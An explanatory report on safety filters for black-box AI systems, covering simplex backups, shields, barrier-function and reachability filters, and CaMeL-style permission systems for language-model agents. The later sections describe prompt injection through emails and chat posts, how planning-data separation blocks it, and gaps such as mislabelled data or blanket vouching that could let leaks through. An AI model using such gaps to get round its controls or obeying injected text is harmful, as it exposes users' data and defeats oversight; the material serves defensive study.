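Engineers who can't extract a reliable model from an AI can treat it as a black box and restrict its outputs. A component between the AI and its surroundings checks each output, so the guarantee depends on that component, however the AI reaches its decisions. The component still needs a model of what the outputs do, which for a robot means a model of how it moves, but for a software agent can be as little as a list of which tools send data out.

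### Handing control to a simpler system

The black-box simplex architecture is a variant of Simplex, a 1990s design with a backup controller simple enough to verify in advance. A monitor switches control to the backup if the untrusted controller might, before the next check, take the system into a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

For the braking robot, the backup can be a program that applies the brakes, which stops the robot within 0.7 m on a dry floor. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the robot travels 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor must hand control to the backup at the first check that finds an obstacle less than 0.9 m away. Checking every 0.01 s would reduce that distance to 0.72 m.

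Some systems have no backup as simple as braking. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. They suggest giving the backup fewer safety rules and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The car could then lose some abilities in unfamiliar conditions but keep its most important guarantee.

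### Shields

A shield is a set of rules, computed in advance, for which actions to forbid in each situation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it from a safety specification and a coarse description of the environment, which they call an abstraction. Their algorithm treats safety as a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment responds in the worst way the abstraction allows. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can stay safe forever, and the shield forbids any action that might lead out of those states.

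One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in the three seconds before a closed valve can reopen. The learning system's task is to save energy, but the shield needs no information about how the heater uses energy.

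A shield can give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. The second version works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But if the AI receives the reward for the replacement action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. Punishing unsafe proposals makes them less likely but doesn't guarantee that they stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

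Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. The algorithm counts the game as won if the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee no longer applies if the real environment does this.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded systems never violated their specifications, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding left performance in Seaquest unchanged and usually sped up learning elsewhere. However, the grid-world shields had an exact description of the environment, and the Seaquest shield read the game's state directly from the simulator, so these tests provide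 little evidence about how shields perform with a flawed abstraction. They call the need for some model of unsafe actions the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

### A barrier-function filter at work

A filter based on a barrier function can correct an action by degrees. The version that Cheng and colleagues use requires the barrier function B to satisfy

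B(next step) ≥ (1 − η)B(now)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. B may therefore shrink by at most a fraction η in each step. If the AI's command would break this rule, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it.

Suppose the braking robot can now brake at any rate a up to 4 m/s², its brakes act immediately, and the filter checks every hundredth of a second. The barrier function is then B = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. At 2 m/s the robot covers about 0.02 m per step, and B shrinks by 0.02(1 − a/4). With η = 0.1, the filter requires 0.02(1 − a/4) ≤ 0.1B, which means

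a ≥ 4 − 20B

The table shows the least braking the filter accepts if the robot is still moving at 2 m/s.

| Distance to the obstacle | B | Least braking rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m | None |
| 0.70 m | 0.20 m | None |
| 0.65 m | 0.15 m | 1 m/s² |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 2 m/s² |
| 0.50 m | 0 | 4 m/s² |

At a distance of 0.6 m, the filter raises a neural network output of 1 m/s² to 2 m/s² but leaves an output of 3 m/s² unchanged.

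The value of η determines how early the filter acts. With η = 1, it starts braking when the obstacle is about 0.52 m away and brakes almost as hard as it can. With η = 0.02, it starts at 1.5 m and brakes more gently, so every run takes longer.

Sometimes no available command satisfies the rule, for example because a motor is too weak. Cheng and colleagues then let the filter fall short by the smallest possible amount ε. If the shortfall never exceeds ε, B can't drop below −ε/η. With η = 0.1, a shortfall of 1 cm per step could add up to 10 cm, enough to cause a collision where the system would otherwise have narrowly stopped in time. A smaller η makes braking gentler but lets the same shortfall per step add up to a larger violation.

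In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the filter's initial model overstated both the mass and the length by 40%. During the first round of training, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region because the learned controller was still poor. By the last round, the filter no longer intervened. Their method trains the controller on the corrected actions, so it learns to stay within the limits by itself. The guarantee still requires a set of states in which a safe correction always exists, and they note that such a set is difficult to compute.

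### Filters computed from recorded motion

Engineers can also build a filter without writing down equations of motion. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute a robot's reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps, from recorded data. Their method has four stages:

1. Before training, the robot moves under random commands in an empty space for 500 time steps while the engineers record its motion.
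2. When the AI proposes a plan, an algorithm fits a simple linear model to the recordings and predicts where the plan will take the robot.
3. The algorithm enlarges each prediction to allow for noise, errors in the fit and gaps between the recorded points.
4. If an enlarged set touches an obstacle, the algorithm adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous one.

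The robot starts stationary, and its first safe plan is to stay that way. Every accepted plan ends with the robot at a standstill, so it always has a safe plan to fall back on.

The allowance for gaps in the data is Lδ/2 per step, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the robot's motion and δ is the largest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbour. If L is 1 and δ is 2 cm, each step adds 1 cm of uncertainty, or about 8 cm over an eight-step plan if the uncertainty simply adds up. Sparse data or a large L can enlarge the sets until no useful plan passes.

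The proof assumes that L and δ are valid, that the noise stays within known limits and that the robot can stop within a known number of steps. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that the robot senses them perfectly. Selim and colleagues estimated L from the recordings and found by experiment, not proof, that 500 time steps were enough. A drone's motion depends on at least six numbers, three for its velocity and three for its commanded velocity. 500 samples spread evenly over six variables cover fewer than three values of each.

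The results come from four simulated tasks. The table compares the filtered system with an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

| Task | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Mean speed, unfiltered | Mean speed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 48% | 0% | 0.08 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Four-rotor drone among obstacles | 59% | 0% | 3.7 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| Moving point on a circular path | 11.4% | 0% | 0.86 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
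| Six-rotor drone in wind | 63% | 0% | 3.94 m/s | 3.81 m/s |

Filtering reduced the average speed by about 3% to 13% and took more computing, which raised the four-rotor drone's time per decision from 21 to 60 milliseconds. The filtered systems still reached their goals more often, because fewer of their runs ended in a crash. The wheeled robot's success rate rose from 42% to 57%. With filtering, it never crashed, so it must have run out of time in the other 43% of runs.

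Robots using two competing safety methods had no collisions in the first three tasks but collided in 2% and 7% of runs in the wind. Selim and colleagues had recorded their drone's data in windy conditions too. Their theorem holds only while the recordings represent how the robot moves in use, so it might not hold in a stronger wind.

### Permissions for software agents

A language-model agent that reads email and sends messages has no equations of motion, but engineers can still restrict its actions. They mainly try to prevent prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains text that the agent treats as an instruction from its user. Training a model to ignore such text makes these attacks succeed less often, but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

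CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy.

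Suppose a user asks the agent to message Bob at an address that someone posted in a chat channel. The plan has three steps: read the channel, have the second model find the address, and send the message. A malicious post can't add a fourth step, because the planning model never receives the post. The post could still cause the second model to return the wrong address, so a policy may require recipients to come from a trusted source. That policy would block the message even if the address were correct.

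*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of the guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't create a new branch. The second part requires every tool call to satisfy the policy. Neither part depends on how easily the second model is fooled.

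The guarantee still relies on assumptions about the surroundings. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), systems of this kind have to trust the user, the planning model and the tools, among other things. The labels and policies must also be correct. If a shared folder is marked as private when outsiders can read it, the interpreter may allow a leak. The labels act as a small world model of who can see what. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove strong claims about where information flows.

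### What the permissions cost

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents. CaMeL completed 49, or 51%. The test included no attacks, so every task CaMeL blocked was legitimate. It blocked at least 17, including six of the 21 tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Another 22 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce these failures.

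According to Kolluri and colleagues, such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a blocked action as a failure even when the agent could have asked a person for approval. Many commercial agents without these defences already ask before any action with serious consequences. An agent that tracks where its data came from needs to ask only when an action doesn't clearly comply with the policy. In their tests, even a basic version of such an agent reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 and completed at least as many tasks.

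The agent Prudentia takes the policies into account when planning, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once rather than approve ten separate actions. But if the email is malicious, vouching for it removes the protection for all ten.

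Other successors extend what a policy can cover. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and checks every possible path through it before the agent acts. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the seven mostly to illustrate rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows a difference in scope rather than reliability. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the original idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes the whole plan, including alternatives for different situations, before a second model looks at the screen.

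The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a team can lack control-flow integrity even if every member has it, because one agent may treat a message from another as a trusted instruction when it contains untrusted data. They address this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with the new method. The last two figures are close, but 0.2% is an average over the attacks in one benchmark, whereas control-flow integrity is meant to hold against every attack. The new method also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

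### Specifications that hold in every possible world

Some specifications need no world model. A sorting program is correct if, for every list it receives, its output contains the same items, each the same number of times, in ascending order. This definition doesn't depend on what the items stand for or what anyone does with them. Both requirements are needed, since a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the one about order.

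A proof that a program correctly sorts lists of every length is valid even if an AI that nobody understands wrote the program. Suppose the program takes one item at a time and inserts it into a sorted list, just before the first larger item, or at the end if there is none. Everything before the new item is then no larger than it, and everything after it is larger, so the list stays sorted and gains exactly one item. The program starts with an empty list, which is already sorted, so repeating this step sorts any list correctly.

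Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of this kind at the top of their scale of world models. They also describe an AI that may only interact with a theorem prover and add proved statements to a library. If the prover is sound, every statement in the library follows from the axioms, regardless of the AI's goals.

Most practical tasks require some model of the world. Another of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The new program must behave like the old one and must not contain certain kinds of security flaw. The first requirement looks like the one for sorting, but their version includes a world model of which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

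A specification that holds in every world can limit the commands sent to a robot, but not how the robot moves. A program can guarantee that it never requests more than 0.25 m/s, but the robot may still roll faster down a ramp. Such specifications therefore constrain only the output. They are enough when people need only a correct output, as in sorting or mathematics, but they can't establish that using the output will do no harm.

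### Harm through permitted outputs

A filter prevents only the harms its designers describe. A hospital robot with a perfect collision filter could still deliver the wrong medicine. CaMeL can stop a malicious email from making an AI system send a user's files to a stranger, but the email may still distort the summary that the user reads. The user might then cancel a meeting or pay a false invoice, even though no tool call violated the policy.

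Advice is the hardest output to limit because its effects depend on what people do with it. As with persuasion, ruling out harmful answers would require a very detailed world model. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues list models of the human body and of the environmental causes of illness. They also consider requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to determine what a black-box system believes.

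Developers can instead block outputs that meet a simpler criterion, such as mentioning a dose above the recommended maximum. This would prevent some accidents. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. A dose below the maximum can also be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, and the filter can't detect this from the text alone.

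Restricting the AI to very short answers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it may answer only yes or no, and a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The filter has to permit both answers, or the system would be useless. To block the harmful one, the filter would need information about how the medicines interact and what else the patient is taking.
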